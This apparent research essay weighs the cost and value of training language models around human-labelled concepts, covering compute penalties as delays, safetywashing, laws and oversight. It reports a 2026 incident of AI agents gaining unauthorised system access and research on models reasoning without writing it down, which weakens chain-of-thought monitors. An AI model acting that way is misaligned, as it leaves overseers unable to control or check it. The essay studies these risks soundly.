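Language models chose and applied the concepts in Atlas, the system that labelled Steerling's text. The categories still come indirectly from people, because those models learned from human writing. But training on their labels is close to distillation, so any gain in learning speed could come from what those models had already learned rather than from human categories.

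For oversight, it matters more that people can check what a concept means and whether the labels fit, which takes much less work than writing the labels. If auditors check 400 randomly chosen labels and find 20% wrong, the true error rate is probably between 16% and 24%, whether the collection has a million labels or a trillion. Auditors need to sample rare concepts separately, though, because a harmful behaviour may depend on a concept that appears in only a few documents.

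Automatic annotation can also pass the annotator's mistakes on to the concept model and its overseers. If the annotator labels manipulative messages as friendly advice, the concept model learns the same confusion, and an overseer who reads its concepts sees "friendly advice" when the model manipulates someone. Checking the labels with a model from the annotator's family would probably miss the mistake. Some human labels, or at least human audits, are therefore worth paying for even when they don't speed up learning.

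### A compute penalty measured in months

AI developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a compute penalty can be expressed as a delay. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They estimate that the training compute needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. If a method needs p times as much compute, better algorithms make up the difference in

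12 × ln p / ln 6 months.

An 18% penalty makes p 1.18 and the delay 1.1 months. Nobody has measured an 18% penalty for concept supervision. The figure corresponds to a 1% higher loss in Guide Labs' ordinary autoregressive models. For its small diffusion models, the rough estimate was two to five times the compute.

| Compute needed | Delay if efficiency doubles each year | Delay at sixfold a year | Delay at fiftyfold a year |
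|---|---|---|---|
| 1.18 times | 2.9 months | 1.1 months | 0.5 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 4.6 months | 2.1 months |
| 5 times | 28 months | 10.8 months | 4.9 months |

Ho and colleagues' estimates range from no improvement to fiftyfold improvement a year, mainly because they had only three model families from which to estimate how much extra compute increases capability. Without algorithmic improvement, a developer could make up for the penalty only by buying more compute.

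A fixed percentage produces a fixed delay, so the developer stays about a month behind instead of losing another month every year. The delay is shorter when measured against overall progress, which also includes growing compute budgets. On Ho and colleagues' scale, 18% more compute adds about 0.03 units of capability, and the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year, so the developer would be about 18 days behind.

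### Why a developer might still refuse

A month's delay can matter when competing models are close in capability. The ten most capable models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress. An 18% penalty would equal about a seventh of that gap. A fivefold penalty would lower a model's capability by 0.27 units, enough to move the leader out of the top ten.

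The commercial loss can also be much larger than the compute bill. On a $1 billion training run, an 18% penalty comes to $180 million. If the delay lowered the chance of having the best model from 50% to 45%, and having it were worth $10 billion, the expected loss would be another $500 million. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a developer might reject a tax that looks small as a share of its budget.

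Leike suggests that safety measures that reduce a model's performance by even 10% could be prohibitive in a competitive market, because customers who use models through an API can easily switch suppliers. He gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was used less. He acknowledges that the products also differed in other ways.

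Uncertainty makes developers more reluctant. Guide Labs measured its offset on small models, so a frontier developer would have to risk a much larger run on the assumption that the offset stays small. An overhead of 18% is much less attractive if it could turn out to be 100%. The developer would also have to fit the concept layer into a training procedure that its engineers have spent years tuning.

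A rule requiring every frontier developer to use the concept layer would remove much of the competitive objection. If all of them accepted the same one-month delay, none would fall behind the others, although customers would get each improvement a month later. Each developer would still gain by quietly ignoring the rule, so someone would have to check that its models used the concept layer and that the concepts affected their answers.

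Developers might also limit the safety tax to the riskiest work. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* argues for using expensive, specialised agents only on tasks that carry catastrophic risk, which it puts at fewer than 1% of the total. If such an agent cost ten times as much to run and handled 1% of tasks, the total running cost would rise by 9%. But most of the expense of concept supervision comes in training, and the developer would need to train a second model for a small share of its business. It would also need to recognise the dangerous tasks in advance.

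Leike makes a related argument that a performance tax matters less for AI systems that do alignment research, because they don't have to compete for customers. If the research would normally cost 1% as much as developing the next model, a 1,000% tax raises that to only 11%. A company might therefore use an interpretable model internally even if it would never sell it.

### Faster learning also means faster capabilities

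A negative tax solves the adoption problem but also brings dangerous capabilities sooner. If concept labels cut the compute needed to train a large model to a quarter, then by the formula above, every level of capability would arrive about nine months earlier. This could leave society less prepared, unless the safety benefit of readable concepts made up for the lost time.

Developers could also use concept labels to speed up learning without making their models interpretable. Multitask training teaches a model to predict the concepts alongside the answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the predicted concepts. In the experiments by Koh and colleagues, it performed nearly as well as the best bottlenecks on the X-rays and better than all of them on the birds. Comparing a bottleneck with an end-to-end model can therefore overstate the incentive to build interpretable models, because a company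 that has paid for the labels will compare the bottleneck with the other models it could train on them.

*Here are some different things you might have clustered as "alignment tax"* makes the distinction more generally. Alignment work might improve AI on average while the nearest safe version of a transformative system remains harder to build than the nearest dangerous one, so the post objects to treating the average improvement alone as grounds for optimism. It replies to *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), which argues that a large tax looks increasingly unlikely. The 2024 post also reports a survey of over 100 grant-funded alignment researchers, about 70% of whom rejected the idea that people should avoid alignment research that might advance capabilities. Their answers show that the field tolerates this side effect, but they don't show whether it is harmful.

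Another worry is that companies will present ordinary capability improvements as safety advances. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) call this "safetywashing" in their paper *Safetywashing*. They combined each model's standard benchmark results into one capability score, using the direction along which results varied most across models. They then compared how 26 chat models ranked by this score with how they ranked on safety benchmarks.

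Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 78.7% correlation with capability. For Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, the correlation was 62.1%. Capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other, so the two alignment tests tracked capability about as closely as capability benchmarks track one another. Ren and colleagues recommend that new safety benchmarks report their correlation with capability.

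Guide Labs' claim that capability and interpretability improve together deserves the same scrutiny. A larger model would probably detect labelled concepts better, but that might not make it easier to oversee.

But a method may still be useful for safety despite a high correlation. Even if larger models are better at both tasks, concept supervision can still make a model of a given size easier to oversee. To measure that benefit, researchers could plant the same faults in two equally capable models, one trained with concept supervision and one without, and count how many faults auditors find in each. If auditors find no more faults in the concept model, its faster learning is only a capability gain.

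### What customers want

Medicine is the most promising early market for concept supervision. The method saves most where reliably labeled images are scarce, as they are in medicine, and a radiologist can inspect and correct the model's findings. A model trained this way could therefore be both cheaper to develop and more useful to a hospital. General-purpose chatbots are unlikely to gain both benefits, because they have plenty of text to learn from and their users mostly see only the final answer.

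US lenders must give people the specific main reasons for refusing them credit, and a model that calculates its decision from named factors could supply those reasons. Leakage would make the stated reasons misleading, for example if the value for "short credit history" also carried information about an applicant's neighbourhood. Many lenders can meet the requirement with simple scoring models, so the rule doesn't necessarily create demand for interpretable language models.

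Guide Labs hopes to sell control over a model's behaviour as well as explanations of it. In its safety test, changing Steerling-8B's concepts reduced harmful responses more than training a LLaMA model of similar size on 10,000 corrective examples did. If this held up, developers could spend less labour on safety training. But the two methods started from different models. The test also used only harmful prompts, so it didn't measure how often changing concepts would block harmless requests.

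The company also traces outputs to similar documents in the training data, which could help customers with copyright claims, although similarity alone doesn't show that a document caused an output. Adebayo presents legal work, hiring and clinical support as areas that need accountable AI, but buyers in those areas may not accept a weaker model to get accountability.

### What the laws require

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring readable models. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. The Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models, and developers of the most powerful ones must also evaluate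 and reduce systemic risks.

None of these provisions prescribes how a model must work internally. A company can try to comply by testing, documenting and explaining an ordinary model. An interpretable model may make it easier to show compliance with the Act, but developers can choose a cheaper option if regulators accept it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, focus on the largest developers. Both require published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents. Neither requires concept labels or any other training that makes models interpretable by design. They could still have an indirect effect, since a company whose framework relies on a particular oversight method will need a replacement if that method stops working.

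The legal scholars O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that advances in AI capability must not reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI. They cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A law based on this principle would change developers' incentives far more than current laws do, especially if developers had to show that their oversight still worked before releasing a stronger model.

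### Oversight when models write less down

Frontier developers mostly describe oversight as monitoring, not as training a model around human concepts. Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, call monitorability a core pillar of OpenAI's safety cases, the company's structured arguments that its work is safe enough to continue. A monitor can examine a model's actions, its internal activity or its chain of thought. The chain of thought is attractive because reasoning models already produce it, so reading it requires no new architecture or concept labels.

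This inexpensive source of information is becoming less reliable. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, published *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026). It found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes.

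OpenAI's research suggests the same. Wang and colleagues found that models that predict text better in pretraining can do more reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its chain of thought reveals. Wang and colleagues expect that as models grow more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought.

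These findings make interpretable-by-design training more valuable, because developers who lose one means of oversight will pay more for another. Concept activations don't depend on a model writing out its reasoning. But Steerling's exact decomposition covers only the last step before each token, and most of a model's unwritten reasoning would happen in earlier layers. A concept layer could show that the model is about to write about explosives without showing the reasoning that led there. Monitoring also keeps some value, and AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) still describes it as a core way to stop an agent before it causes harm.

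### The case for explaining ordinary models afterwards

Developers who doubt that chain of thought will last can still avoid the penalty from concept labels if they learn to read ordinary models. Cammarata's evidence suggests that networks may form readable features without such labels. Analysing a finished model also puts no constraint on its training, so a company can use its best model and apply better tools later without retraining it. Accepting an 18% penalty would be wasteful if the labels produced only features that researchers could find without them.

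Adebayo argues that the tools for explaining finished models are untrustworthy because nothing in training forces a model to suit them. One experiment randomised the last layer of an image model and applied 15 methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a prediction. The methods still produced plausible pictures, even though randomising the layer had destroyed part of what the model had learned. Sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into simpler features, have a similar problem. Versions with random components matched fully trained ones on several tests, and training the same autoencoder from different random starting points produced different sets of features.

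These failures are serious but specific to particular tools. They show that researchers need to compare a tool's explanation with the one it gives for a damaged or random model. Concept models need an equivalent control, such as training on shuffled labels, before anyone can trust the names of their concepts. Steerling-8B also relies on explanations made after training for the concepts it discovers.

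The choice also depends on how many models a developer expects to examine. Explaining a finished model may take months of expert work, some of which must be repeated for each new model. A concept library takes more work at the beginning, but the developer can reuse it and compare successive models in the same terms. If explaining each new model took longer than the month or so that a small training penalty adds, concept supervision could get an inspected model to customers sooner. A company willing to release models without inspecting them would not gain this advantage.
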